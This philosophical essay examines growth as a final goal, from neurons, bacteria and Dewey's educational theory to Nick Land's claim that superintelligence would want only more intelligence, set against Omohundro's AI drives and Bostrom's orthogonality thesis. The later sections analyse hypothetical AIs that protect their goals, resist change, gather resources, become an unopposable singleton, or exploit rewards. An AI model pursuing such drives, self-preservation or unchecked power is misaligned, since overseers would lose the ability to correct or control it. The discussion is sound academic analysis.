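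In *Brain Function and Adaptive Systems*, Klopf (1972) called animals heterostats, systems that seek a maximum rather than a steady state. In his theory, they maximise the excitation of their neurons minus the inhibition, which he identified with pleasure minus pain. Each neuron contributes by adjusting its own connections. If more excitation reaches a neuron within about a second of its firing, the excitatory connections that made it fire become stronger. If inhibition arrives instead, the inhibitory connections that were active when it fired become stronger.

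Klopf arrived at this theory by comparing neurons with people and brains with societies, and he conceded that the reasoning was less than rigorous. He still gave homeostasis a role. He thought that deeper parts of the brain send out excitation when an animal's decisions bring its body nearer to balance. An animal would then have to look after its body to get the excitation, which would make survival a subgoal.

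*Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) finds a real difference between minimising a drive and maximising a quantity, even though minimising a drive is the same as maximising its negative. A drive can't fall below zero, but a quantity to be maximised may have no known limit. Barto draws a similar distinction between looking for a website and looking for the best wine. Other critics besides Klopf found homeostasis too limiting, and *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon*, by Bechtel and Bich, describes several of their proposals. Bechtel and Bich believe, though, that early theorists of control systems had obscured a broader idea in Cannon's own work.

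Some evidence favours Klopf. Barto notes that animals eagerly eat foods with no obvious benefit to their tissues, and that they have favourites even when they aren't hungry. Keramati and Gutkin can explain much of this. In their model, the brain estimates from taste how much a mouthful will reduce the drive, and a very tasty food can make the estimate too high. Olds's rats, which pressed a pedal for brain current all day and night, are harder to explain this way. The current has no taste and restores nothing in the body, so it would have to imitate the brain's signal for a reduced drive.

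Even if Klopf is right about those rats, they were not pursuing growth, and neither was the agent that had learned to take the sweet from the puzzle box every time.

The bacterium fits neither theory neatly. It keeps its internal chemistry within narrow limits, but it has no setpoint for the sugar outside. Its receptors adjust to whatever amount surrounds it, so it continues towards the source for as long as it can detect a rise. Growth, meaning an increase in the cell's own material, is a better test of the cell's priorities. Well-fed *E. coli* can double in size and divide about every 20 minutes. When food runs out, they almost stop growing and make proteins that protect them from damage, which suggests that maintenance takes priority when it conflicts with growth.

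A starved cell may be preserving itself so that it can divide later. Natural selection favours cells that leave more descendants, so there is a good case that growth and division are the cell's design objective. But the cell's own regulation puts survival first, and the cell grows when it has enough resources.

### Crystals, flames and tumours

If growth were enough to show that something has a goal, many things would have goals. A salt crystal in strong brine grows as ions settle on its surface and extend its pattern. A flame spreads to new fuel, and a tumour may grow until it kills the patient. Whether these things have goals depends partly on what it means for a part or process to be *for* something, which philosophers of biology explain in several ways.

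Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a part's function is whatever it contributes to some ability of a larger system that an investigator wants to explain. This account excludes none of the three. A chemist explaining how crystals grow could say that the steps on a crystal's surface have the function of catching ions.

Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and others explain function by a history of selection instead. On their selected-effects account, the heart's function is to pump blood and not to make a thumping noise, because hearts helped earlier animals leave descendants by pumping. An ordinary salt crystal has no such history. A flame can start another flame, but it doesn't pass on variations that make some lines of flames spread better than others. Neither therefore has growth as a function.

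The organisational account, which Matteo Mossio and colleagues set out in 2009, explains function by how a system works now. A part has a function if it helps to maintain an organised system that in turn maintains the part. The crystal fails this test because it can persist on a dry shelf for years without doing anything.

A candle flame is harder to exclude because it does maintain itself. Its heat vaporises the wax and draws in fresh air, and without that heat it would go out. Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, even treats fire as an elementary form of life. Burning kindling raises the temperature until the fire can consume sticks and then logs, so once someone has lit it, it grows "of its own accord". Kiefer adds that a larger fire is not more complex in any interesting way. Mossio and colleagues rule the flame out on similar grounds, since it doesn't make distinct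 parts that contribute in different ways, as a cell makes enzymes and a membrane. Requiring adaptivity also excludes the flame, because it does nothing to find more wax or use less when the wax runs low.

An adaptive cell counteracts changes that would kill it, and a candle flame does not. This physical difference exists whether or not anyone observes it. It doesn't prove that death is bad for the cell, but it helps to answer a sceptic who says that a dying cell merely stops, as a candle does, and that only an observer would call this a failure.

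A tumour is the hardest case because its cells make their own parts and, when they run short of oxygen, release substances that attract new blood vessels. The cells also vary, and those that divide faster leave more descendants within the body, so they have a history of selection too. A selected-effects theorist can still call the tumour's growth a malfunction by counting only selection between whole animals, in which genes for cell division spread because they helped to build and repair bodies. An organisational theorist can also call it a malfunction by treating the whole body as the system, since the tumour destroys the body that feeds it.

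Both replies explain why the growth is bad for the patient, but neither shows that a tumour cell is less of an agent than a bacterium. One cancer spreads between dogs when they mate, and it has outlived the dog in which it began by thousands of years. Even so, this doesn't show that tumour cells have growth as a goal. Healthy cells mostly divide only when signals from the rest of the body permit it, and much of a tumour's growth comes from damage to those controls.

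### Rewards that someone else wrote

We can also ask whose norm a machine follows. Rafiee and Sutton (2026) ask in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour and whether the criteria come from the system itself. A program that learns from labelled examples meets neither condition, because people supply the right answers. A controller such as a thermostat continually measures how far it is from its target, but someone else chose the target. A reinforcement learning program can judge a whole course of action by its later consequences, which is closer to what animals do, but its reward function still comes from outside.

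Sutton himself stated the reward hypothesis, and he and Rafiee regard rewards for learning progress as a step towards more independent standards. They write that full autonomy, with norms that arise from the agent's own organisation, "remains unrealized", but not that it is impossible.

Kiefer goes further, arguing that random fluctuations in a living body's matter help to produce action, whereas a digital computer has to suppress such fluctuations to keep its code intact. A simulated agent would then have no motivation of its own, whatever reward it was given. He thinks this explains why programs exploit their reward functions, as when a cleaning robot avoids looking at the mess. But Olds's rats were alive and exploited their reward system in much the same way.

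The obvious reply to the enactive view is that no animal chose its rewards either. They came from natural selection, much as the rewards of Singh's simulated agents came from a computer search. If an outside origin disqualifies the program's reward, it should also disqualify hunger.

An enactivist can answer that evolution explains how a cell came to be organised this way, but that its norms depend on what it needs now. A bacterium that chemists assembled from scratch would have no ancestors, but it would need sugar just as much as an evolved one. This is a good defence of the cell, but it also means that a norm's origin doesn't matter. If so, a reward can belong to a machine even though a designer wrote it. The problem with most programs is that they don't need the reward, and keep running just the same if they never get it.

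Yoshida and colleagues hope to build robots that learn to meet several bodily needs at once, which would bring machines closer to living cells. An engineer would choose the setpoint for such a robot's battery charge, but the robot would stop if its battery ran flat, whoever chose the setpoint. It would still be far from a bacterium because it wouldn't make or repair its own parts.

Rafiee and Sutton leave open what an artificial agent would have to maintain, but suggest its battery, its hardware or its learned competence. If it had to maintain its competence, maintenance and growth would be harder to tell apart, because in a changing world a machine would have to keep learning just to stay as capable as it was.

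## Dewey's pupil, whose education aims only at more growth

The American philosopher John Dewey (1859–1952) thought that a person's growth comes second to no other goal, unlike that of a bacterium, which stops growing when food runs out and puts its resources into staying alive. In *Education as Growth*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education* (1916), he complained that people see growth "as having an end, instead of being an end". He thought a school should aim only at its pupils' further growth, and that the best thing it can give them is the inclination to keep learning from life.

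Dewey argued against the common view that childhood is a preparation for adult life. On that view the child is on a waiting list, and the benefit of a lesson may be years away. Dewey thought such a distant benefit seldom motivates a child, so teachers have to add promises of reward and threats of punishment. In the terms psychologists later adopted, teachers who give education a goal outside itself have to rely on extrinsic rewards.

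By growth Dewey meant an increase in what a person can do and understand, and above all in the ability to go on learning. He observed that a chick pecks accurately within hours of hatching, while a human infant takes about six months to judge whether an object is within reach. But because the infant has to try many combinations of movements, it learns methods that work in other situations and gets into the habit of learning. Similarly, a child who learns to read can then learn from books.

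In *Experience & Education* (1938), Dewey calls an experience "miseducative" if it stops or distorts further growth. Suppose two pupils both get 20 sums out of 20 right. One has learned by drill and now dreads arithmetic, while the other understands the method and can apply it to fractions. By Dewey's standard, the second has had a much better education. Even an enjoyable lesson can be miseducative if it leaves the pupil careless.

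Dewey soon applied the idea to the whole of life. Emerson and Ayim (1980), in *Dewey and Peirce on Curriculum and the Three R's*, quote his remark in *Reconstruction in Philosophy* (1920) that growing is "the only end". He also proposed to call people good if they are becoming better and bad if they have begun to get worse, whatever they were like before. If honesty were scored out of 10, someone who rose from 2 to 3 would be good and someone who slipped from 9 to 8 would be bad. Most people would still rather lend money to the second. Dewey's rule may be a good way to encourage people, but a lender also needs to know how honest they are now.

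### Building a house and seeing it

Aristotle's distinction between activities (*energeia*) and processes (*kinesis*) gives a reason to doubt that growth could be an end at all. In *Metaphysics*, he treats seeing as an activity and building as a process. Someone looking at a house has already seen it and can go on seeing it, but someone building a house has not yet built it, and once they have, the building is over. *Whether Pleasure or Contemplation is the Highest Good*, Book 10 of his *Nicomachean Ethics*, adds that seeing is complete at any moment, whereas laying the base of a temple is incomplete because it is only part of making the temple.

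Aristotle counts learning as a process, since a pupil who is learning French has not yet learnt it. He also thinks that abilities exist to be used. People have the art of building, he writes, so that they may build. The pupil therefore learns French in order to know it, and knows it in order to speak or read it. On this view, the point of growth is what people eventually do with their abilities. If each lesson were only for the sake of the next, the pupil would never reach anything that made the lessons worthwhile.

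Dewey's defenders could reply that growing, unlike learning French, has no end point. But then growth would be a process that is never complete, unlike seeing, which is always complete. A child who is growing has already grown, just as someone who sees has already seen, but this isn't enough to make growth an activity. Someone out walking has already walked some of the way, and Aristotle still calls walking a process, because each stretch runs between different places and so is a different piece of walking. Growth has different parts too. Learning the letters is not the same as learning to spell, and neither is the whole of learning to read.

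In the same hour, a girl reading a story could be both getting better at reading, which is a process, and understanding the story, which is an activity that Aristotle would count as complete at every moment. Dewey makes a similar point when he says that a child lives as fully as an adult does. This answers the worry that education keeps putting off its benefits, but it makes understanding the goal instead of growth. The girl could understand a favourite story just as fully on a tenth reading that didn't improve her reading at all.

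Dewey also objected to treating completeness as the ideal. In *Play and Work in the Curriculum*, a later chapter of *Democracy and Education*, he accepts that play is its own end but denies that it is complete from moment to moment. For example, people hunt for fun, but what a hunter does at each moment depends on what they are watching for. Dewey says an action that was complete in the moment would be "purely physical" and have no meaning. This goes too far, because understanding a story is complete by Aristotle's test and is meaningful. But hunting does suggest that people can do something for its own sake while working towards a result.

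Aristotle assumed that when an activity has a separate product, the product is better than the activity. If he was wrong, growth could be incomplete at every moment and still be worth having for its own sake.

### The expert burglar

Even if growth can be an end, it can go in a bad direction. A man may practise burglary until he is an expert. He has grown, so if growth is the only end, his training seems to have been a good education.

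Dewey answers this objection by asking whether growth in burglary "promotes or retards growth in general". The burglar's way of life may cut him off from the opportunities and attitudes that would let him develop in other ways. Dewey leaves readers to decide whether it does. He says only that development in one direction counts as education when, and only when, it leads to continuing growth.

Goldwin Emerson and Maryann Ayim disagree about this reply. Emerson explains and defends Dewey, while Ayim imagines a burglar whose crimes don't stop her from growing intellectually or socially. The burglar moves up from petty theft to armed robbery, and studies business and computing so that she can defraud companies. Stealing takes less time than a job, so she is free to study Anselm's argument for the existence of God. She and other thieves form a corporation, Heist and Company, which provides pensions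 and continuing education.

Ayim also argues that the kinds of growth Dewey approved of fail his own test. A pupil who studies could have used that time to learn to pick pockets, so intellectual growth holds back growth in theft. Every kind of growth takes time from some other kind. Anyone who says that the lost growth in theft doesn't matter has already decided which kinds of growth are worth having.

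Dewey might answer that burglary closes off more kinds of growth than it opens, but that depends on how we divide growth into kinds. If picking locks, climbing drainpipes, wearing disguises and selling stolen goods are four kinds and mathematics is one, burglary offers more kinds of growth than mathematics. Anyone who says mathematics should count for more is using some standard other than the number of kinds.

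Emerson replies that burglary is parasitic, since it works only while most people are honest and trusting. He adds that for Dewey nothing can be good for an individual unless it is good for society. Granger (2000), in *Before Objectivism and Relativism*, similarly holds that educative growth makes people better able to free the capacities of others. This defence is more promising, because a burglar's victims may lose money they would have spent on their own education, and if their growth counts as much as the burglar's, burglary may well reduce growth overall. However, the rule that everyone's growth counts equally is a principle of fairness that doesn't follow from the idea of growth. The defence also misses some cases, since someone who robbed only well-insured millionaires would be doing wrong but might not hold back anybody's growth.

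Dewey's reply does give teachers a way to tell skills that help people go on learning from skills that leave them in a rut, without a list of approved subjects. But it rules out the burglar only if we also assume a view about which growth matters, and whose. Dewey seems to have held such a view. Just before he discusses the burglar, he defends democracy because it promotes "a better quality of human experience". He thinks the quality of an experience depends both on how agreeable it is at the time and on how it affects later experiences, so he is not relying on growth alone.

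### Whether growth needs a criterion

Saito (2000), in *Perfecting Democracy through Holistic Education*, says critics have kept asking "growth toward what?" In Dewey's own time, Isaac Kandel complained that Dewey's philosophy gave children no clear values, and Allan Bloom later complained that it lacked fundamental principles. Nel Noddings, who is more sympathetic to Dewey, thinks some moral decisions need very nearly absolute criteria.

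Richard Rorty thought that Dewey's followers should refuse to give a "criterion of growth". Ralston, in *A More Practical Pedagogical Ideal* (2011), quotes his view that asking for one is a mistake because it cuts the future "down to the size of the present". History gives this some support. A schoolmaster in 1700 who tried to list every worthwhile kind of growth could not have included most of modern science, and might well have thought much of his list unsuitable for girls, so later generations would have done badly to follow it.

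Ralston replies that a teacher who wants to encourage growth can reasonably ask how. The teacher needs some guidance, though that guidance should not turn growth into a means to another ideal. Ralston considers several possibilities, including teaching pupils methods of inquiry that help them correct their own mistakes. Dewey's biographer Alan Ryan, whom Ralston quotes, thinks Dewey did find a criterion, namely democracy. Saito suggests that criteria can be rough sketches that people revise as they discover better ones.

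Rorty's argument is convincing against a list that claims to be final, but a teacher can use a rough sketch without limiting the future to what people value now. Refusing to give a criterion also does not solve the problem of the burglar. A follower of Rorty could rightly say that nobody needs a theory of growth to know that burglary is wrong, but then something other than growth makes it wrong.

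### Unnecessary obstacles

A pupil told only to grow would not know where to start, because she needs something to work on. In *Play and Work in the Curriculum*, Dewey observes that a child playing at boats can turn almost anything into a boat, whereas a child making a toy boat has to keep one result in mind through many steps. He thinks that as children get older they lose interest in activities without visible results, and that people need such results to measure their own powers. But then the child's goal seems to be the boat, with growth only a by-product.

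Games show how an activity can need a goal without being done for the sake of that goal. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His full definition has three parts. A golfer has a goal that someone who doesn't know golf could understand, to get a ball into a hole. The rules forbid more efficient ways of doing this, such as carrying the ball to the hole and dropping it in. The golfer also accepts the rules because they make the game possible. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine also uses an inefficient method, but he isn't playing a game, since he would rather have the machine.

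In *Games and the Good* (2006), Thomas Hurka and John Tasioulas disagree about what is good about games. Hurka argues that games do not fit Aristotle's distinction. Climbing a mountain is a process, because someone who has climbed it is no longer climbing it. But standing at the top has little value, and a helicopter could take the climber there. The value must therefore lie in the climbing, and Hurka thinks it comes largely from the difficulty.

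He illustrates this with a simple score. Each goal that someone achieves is worth one unit, plus one for every other goal they achieved as a means to it. Seven unrelated goals are worth 7 units. Suppose instead that the seven form a pyramid, with two goals leading to each of two larger ones, and those two leading to one at the top. The four lowest goals are worth 1 each, the middle two 3 each and the top one 7, for a total of 17. The total is the same whatever the top goal is, but someone who achieves the other six and fails at the top one gets only 10.

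Tasioulas argues that the main good in games is play rather than achievement. On either view, the process can be worth more than its product. The climber still needs the goal even if, as an Aristotelian could reply, the climber values the exercise of skill, which is complete at every moment. Nobody can exercise a climber's skill without trying to climb something.

In *Games Unlike Life*, Nguyen (2023) distinguishes a player's local goal from their larger purpose in playing. In "striving play", people try hard to win, but they do it for the sake of the struggle or for something else that comes from playing. Climbers at a gym may all try to reach the top of the same wall, but one wants to improve their footwork, another enjoys moving gracefully, and another is showing off to friends. A climber's purpose can also change, as when someone who came to practise discovers the pleasure of moving well.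 Elizabeth Camp points out that this use of temporary goals is common outside games, since people often take up hobbies such as knitting or cooking for their health or for company.

The child with the toy boat could be in a similar position, with the boat as her local goal and growth as her larger purpose. More often, growth will be her teacher's purpose, and she will just be enjoying herself. People can also strive without growing. A climber who enjoys moving gracefully might be happy to climb for twenty years without improving.

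Even a climber who is working on footwork may want only the better footwork. Suppose a pill would immediately give them the best footwork they could ever have. They should take it if they want the ability, but if they want to keep improving, they have a reason to refuse. The pill would leave them nothing to improve, much as a helicopter to the summit would leave a mountaineer nothing to climb. Someone who refused the pill for this reason would have growth in that skill as a final goal. Such a person may be unusual, but their goal is coherent, so Aristotle's distinction doesn't show that growth cannot be an end.

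It is much harder to believe that growth is the only end. A medical student who saw patients only as chances to improve would miss the point of medicine. Hurka argues that a difficult achievement is better if its result is also good in itself. In a world without disease, people could copy everything doctors do as a game, but the game would lack the value of curing someone.

Dewey may not have disagreed. In 1920 he called growth "the only moral 'end'", and the quotation marks around "end" are his. He also wrote that when a situation calls for better health, health is the supreme good there and not a means to something else. He used "growth" to name what such improvements have in common, not a further goal beyond them. On this reading, a doctor can treat the patient's recovery as an end in itself and grow by pursuing it.

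## A superintelligence that wants only more intelligence

Dewey thought growth was the only end in a person's life, and the British philosopher Nick Land holds a similar view about machines. He thinks an AI that keeps improving will eventually have only one real goal, to become more intelligent. Growth here means an increase in an agent's ability to predict, plan and solve problems. Land developed this view in opposition to the more common one that almost any highly intelligent machine would try to improve itself, but only as a means to some other goal.

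### Why a chess robot would improve itself

In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems will tend to study their own workings, improve themselves, protect themselves and their goals, and gather resources, whatever their designers built them for. He called these tendencies drives because they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

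His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. A better algorithm would help it in every later game, so it has a strong reason to look for one. Suppose it wins 60 per cent of its games and has time for 1,000 more. If rewriting its program takes as long as 100 games and raises its success rate to 70 per cent, it will win 630 games instead of 600. But if it has time for only 500 games, rewriting would give it 280 wins instead of 300, so it should keep its current program.

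The robot would also have to be careful about what it changed. A mistake that altered its goal would affect every later game, and the robot would judge those games by the goal it has now. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist talks it into wanting to burn them. He expects AI systems to guard their goals against such changes, with rare exceptions. For example, an agent might make itself want revenge, and let its enemies know, to deter them.

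He also doubts that designers could stop a powerful system from improving itself. If they made it averse to changing its own code, it might build a second system that calculates better. But if it were averse to the existence of any system more capable than itself, it would be as averse to building the second system as to changing its own code.

### Two theses about intelligence and goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed these ideas into two theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Among these goals he includes cognitive enhancement, which means improving the agent's own reasoning.

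He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. An agent could have a great deal of this skill and use it only to count the grains of sand on an island. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, supports the thesis by imagining that aliens offer people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. An AI that wanted paperclips for their own sake would need only the same kind of reasoning.

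A really intelligent agent could go on counting sand if discovering what is worth wanting takes something other than skill at planning. Bostrom illustrates this with a man invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit. The man cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than a slight ache next Wednesday. This may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at arranging for all his pain to come on Tuesdays.

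Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple agent couldn't hold a complicated goal in its memory, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also prefers not to call self-improvement a drive, because most people have good reason to fill in their tax returns, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

If both theses are right, we can't infer an AI's final goal from its efforts to improve itself, because a machine that counts sand and one that calculates the digits of π would try to improve themselves in much the same ways. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) likewise describes the drives as instrumental subgoals.

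### Land's reversal

Land accepts Omohundro's list of drives but denies that they serve anything further. In *Against Orthogonality*, a blog post quoted in Malcolm Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017), he holds that the drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". He argues that nature has never produced a final goal "except through hypertrophy", or overgrowth, "of an instrumental value". For example, people may want friends for their own sake, but on this view they do so because allies helped their ancestors survive.

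Land also holds that an intelligence that uses itself to improve itself will outcompete one that serves any other goal. The argument can be reconstructed in four steps:

1. Selection turns means into ends, and every final goal in nature began as a means.
2. Intelligence is the most widely useful means, so agents devoted to improving it will defeat agents that use it for some outside goal.
3. Advanced AIs will compete for long enough that this difference decides which of them survive.
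4. The survivors will therefore have their own improvement as their final goal.

Land welcomes this future even if humans have no place in it, but Pollack does not. Pollack finds it plausible that human values began as aids to survival, but he regards the claim that there are no purposes outside nature as a statement of faith. If there are none, he says, he is free to choose his own goals, such as the health and happiness of human societies. This is a good answer to anyone who says that people ought to put intelligence first, but the prediction about machines could still be true.

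### Means that harden into ends

Selection can turn a means into an end, as the computer search in Singh's experiments did with opening boxes. But those agents came to want half-open boxes, not improvement. Natural selection has also produced many different final goals, including sugar, sex and company. Once such a goal exists, pursuing it can even work against the reproductive success it was selected for, as when people use contraception.

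Land's supporters reply that intelligence is a special case because it helps an animal in nearly every way of life, whereas a claw helps in only one. They add that human goals have widened as people have learned more. An urge to see the next valley has grown into astronomy, which would have made no sense to the people who first had the urge. This is fair evidence that intelligence changes what people pursue. But astronomers still want food and the respect of their colleagues, so no single new goal has replaced the older ones.

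The desire to improve may also be less likely to harden into a goal in itself as intelligence increases. In simulations by Sorg and his colleagues, birds gained from a liking for exploration only when they couldn't plan far enough ahead. A superintelligence would be extremely good at working out when to improve itself, so it would have less to gain than any animal from wanting improvement for its own sake.

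### Paperclips now or later

An agent that wants intelligence can defeat one that wants paperclips only if the two behave differently while they are competing. Suppose an AI that wants paperclips can make a million a year. In any year, it can instead spend all its time improving itself, which doubles the number it can make in each later year. It knows it has ten years left. If it makes paperclips every year, it will end up with 10 million. If it improves itself for nine years and makes paperclips in the tenth, it will have 512 million, and no other plan gives it more.

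For nine years, then, it would act just as an AI that cared only about intelligence would, so selection during those years couldn't favour either of them. Several of Land's critics make this point when they say that an agent can put its final goal aside until it has won.

The two do differ in other circumstances:

| Situation | AI that wants paperclips | AI that wants intelligence |
|---|---|---|
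| Improvement will lead to more paperclips later | Improves itself | Improves itself |
| There is too little time for improvement to pay off | Makes paperclips | Improves itself |
| A new ability would be of no use in making paperclips | Ignores it | Acquires it |
| A reliable adviser offers to do its thinking for less | Accepts | Keeps thinking for itself |

The middle two rows follow from what Bostrom says about the value of information. Knowledge that will never affect an agent's decisions is worth nothing to it, unless it values knowledge for its own sake. In three of the four rows, the AI that wants intelligence spends time or resources that the other AI saves. If they were competing for factories or electricity, these differences would tend to favour the AI that wanted paperclips.

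Land's argument is strongest where improvement is risky. In a well-known thought experiment, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. In Land's version, the pill makes Gandhi vastly more intelligent but may also change his values in ways he can't foresee without taking it. Land thinks anyone who refuses this pill trusts something more than intelligence, and will lose to those who take it.

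One reply is that Gandhi has a third option, which is to look for a safer way to become more intelligent. An agent with a fixed goal may also have reason to take the pill. Suppose the paperclip AI expects to make 1 million paperclips without the pill. With it, the AI will make 100 million if it still wants paperclips and none if it doesn't. It should take the pill if its chance of keeping its goal is greater than 1 in 100.

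Still, an agent that cares about its goal has to spend time checking each improvement, so a reckless agent that skips the checks could have an advantage. But an AI that wanted to go on becoming more intelligent would have as much reason to check as the paperclip AI, because the pill might leave it extremely intelligent but interested only in stamps. Only an agent that didn't care what it wanted next could gain this advantage.

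Land also argues that nobody can think about whether to put thinking first without having already put it first. But using something to make a decision isn't the same as valuing it above everything else. A walker can use a map to decide where to go without caring more about maps than about the destination.

### The cost of keeping a simple goal

According to a 2026 restatement of Land's argument, an outside goal slows an agent down even when the agent puts it aside. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips, for example, starts with a rough human category for bits of bent wire. As it learns more physics, it will describe the world in quite different terms, and each time its theories change, it will have to work out again what counts as a paperclip. An agent that aims directly at intelligence or power is supposed to avoid this work, and in a long enough competition, even a small saving could be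 decisive.

Suppose an AI without the burden doubles its abilities every year, while the paperclip AI multiplies its own by 1.98, or 1 per cent less. If they start at the same level, the paperclip AI will be at about 90 per cent of its rival's level after ten years and 37 per cent after a hundred. But a head start could matter more. If the paperclip AI began a year earlier, it would stay ahead for about 68 years, and by then it might have secured most of the available resources. Bostrom notes that an agent that starts late may find nothing left to colonise.

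The AI also probably wouldn't have to repeat this effort every year. It could put off the translation along with the manufacturing by keeping a few sample paperclips and a note to work out later what they are. Bostrom accepts that an agent may discard part of its goal if storing or processing that part takes too many resources. But he weighs those resources against the chance that the part will ever make a difference, and an AI's only final goal is likely to make a very large difference.

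A superintelligence that wants only more intelligence would also have to translate its goal into new concepts. Intelligence is a human category, and an AI with new theories of computation would have to reconsider what counted as an improvement in it. If anything, a paperclip is easier to recognise than an improvement in intelligence.

Defenders of the restatement point out, more convincingly, that real neural networks don't store their goals separately from what learning changes, so their goals may well drift. But this doesn't show that the goals would drift toward intelligence, since an AI whose goal is to make paperclips could as easily end up with the goal of making staples.

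Readers of the restatement have also questioned its claim that a universe full of paperclips would have no value, while growing intelligence can create new value. When asked to define "value," a defender said it means that interesting things exist, as judged by the most intelligent agent available. By that definition, a universe full of paperclips would be very valuable if the most intelligent agent loved paperclips.

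### An agent without rivals

Selection requires a population whose members differ and do not all survive. Bostrom considers the possibility that one superintelligence gets so far ahead that nobody can oppose it, leaving no such population. He calls such an agent a singleton. An agent that expected to be the first superintelligence, and had a goal with no natural limit, would have an especially strong reason to improve itself quickly. If it became a singleton, it could keep its final goal, however odd.

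Land's supporters reply that a singleton will always need intelligence to repair itself, watch for dangers it doesn't yet understand, and prevent its own copies from turning against it. That may be so, but these are reasons for the singleton to use and improve its intelligence in order to protect its goal, which is what Bostrom's theory predicts.

The copies are a more serious problem for Bostrom, because they could bring selection back. If a singleton spread across many star systems, some copies might change slightly and begin to multiply for their own sake, as tumour cells do in a body. Bodies often suppress such cells, and a superintelligence might be better at suppressing such copies. Bostrom observes that a singleton unsure of its own stability might also avoid developing technologies that could threaten it. An AI that wanted only more intelligence would be slower to give up a useful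 technology for the sake of stability.

Without rivals, a difference in final goals may take a very long time to become visible. Bostrom thinks even an agent that cared only about its home planet would have reason to gather resources from far beyond it, to build defences and calculate better plans. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32. An agent must eventually stop expanding, because the accelerating expansion of the universe is carrying distant regions out of reach. An AI that had been saving all its resources for paperclips would then have no reason to keep waiting.

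### Surviving and wanting

Even if competition does continue, and only agents that constantly improve themselves survive, it doesn't follow that they want improvement. In a town with many bakeries, the ones that stay open are mostly profitable. One baker may care about money, another about good bread, and a third about keeping the family business going. An economist can predict that the surviving bakeries will be profitable without knowing the bakers' motives.

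Selection acts on what agents do, so we can infer from it what the survivors are good at and, at most, that self-improvement is their design objective. To infer their final goals, Land needs to show that agents with other goals would be worse at improving themselves. His argument therefore depends heavily on how much an agent loses by having to translate another goal into self-improvement.

Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, yet few people make having as many descendants as possible their final goal. Land takes this as evidence that intelligent creatures outgrow the goals that an outside process tries to give them, and that a machine built to make paperclips would too. Yudkowsky takes it as evidence that a powerful process of selection can produce minds that want something else entirely. Both conclusions are reasonable. But if minds don't reliably come to want what selection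 rewards, Land can't assume that competition between AIs will make them want intelligence, even if competition rewards it.

### Neither independent nor locked together

"Orthogonal" means at right angles. On a graph with intelligence along one axis and final goals along the other, Bostrom's agents could be almost anywhere. Land's agents would fall on a diagonal, because more intelligence always goes with a stronger desire for intelligence. Some critics of both think the relation is oblique, meaning that goals tend to change as intelligence increases but don't all converge on the same one.

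These critics distinguish two versions of the orthogonality thesis. The weaker version is that a highly intelligent agent with almost any goal could exist. The stronger is that building such an agent involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself, however strange the goal is. Most of the critics' arguments are against the stronger version. Bostrom says his own thesis doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice.

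One argument for obliqueness concerns goals that depend on a mistaken picture of the world. A traveller who wants to reach the edge of the earth has to revise this goal after learning that the earth is round. He might decide to sail around it, visit the South Pole, or stay at home. Neither his old goal nor his new knowledge settles which of these comes closest to what he wanted.

Another argument is that intelligent agents tend to remove conflicts among their preferences. Omohundro describes someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. This person could drive in circles forever, using up fuel without ending up better off. An agent that noticed the problem would have a reason to change its preferences, so we should expect circular preferences to become rarer as intelligence increases. But a steady preference for more paperclips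 over fewer is consistent, so the argument rules out some goals without favouring growth over the rest.

A third argument is that an agent's beliefs and values can be impossible to tell apart from its choices. In the standard theory, an agent chooses the action *a* with the highest expected value:

$$\sum_w P(w)\,U(a,w)$$

Here *P(w)* is how probable the agent thinks a possible world *w* is, and *U(a,w)* is how much it values the result of action *a* in that world. Only the product of the two matters. Suppose an AI has to build a paperclip factory in the north or the south. The northern factory would make 4 tonnes in a mild winter and none in a harsh one. The southern factory would make 3 tonnes in a harsh winter and none in a mild one.

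| | Probability of a mild winter | Value of a tonne in a mild winter | Value of a tonne in a harsh winter | Northern factory | Southern factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Second AI | 1/3 | 2 | 1 | 2.67 | 2 |

Both AIs prefer the north by the same proportion. They would also agree about any other choice that depended on the winter, although one expects milder weather and the other cares more about paperclips made in mild weather. If what looks like a belief could equally be a value, it isn't obvious that learning changes an agent's beliefs without changing its values.

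This last argument works best for an agent that we can observe only from outside. If engineers built a chess robot with a separate record of its goal, they could read the record. Still, the arguments together make it likely that a mind without such a record would change its goals somewhat as it became more intelligent. They give no reason to think it would end up wanting intelligence above all.

### More intelligence at what?

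An AI that wants only more intelligence needs a way to tell when it has more. Suppose it must choose between a change that would make it better at proving theorems but worse at designing engines, and one that would do the opposite. An AI that wants paperclips can work out which change would lead to more of them, but one that wants only intelligence has no basis for choosing. Dewey's idea of growth had a similar problem, since it couldn't by itself rule out growth into an expert burglar.

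A superintelligence that wants only more intelligence can't improve its average performance over every possible problem if all problems count equally, because every method then has the same average. For example, suppose it has to predict the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s. For every string that continues with a 0, there is another that is the same up to that point and continues with a 1, so any method of prediction will be right exactly half the time on average. One method can do better than another only if some strings count for more, and the agent needs a reason for counting them that way.

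A superintelligence could instead try to have as many options as possible, but, as with empowerment, it might then be satisfied with operating a switch that had enough settings.

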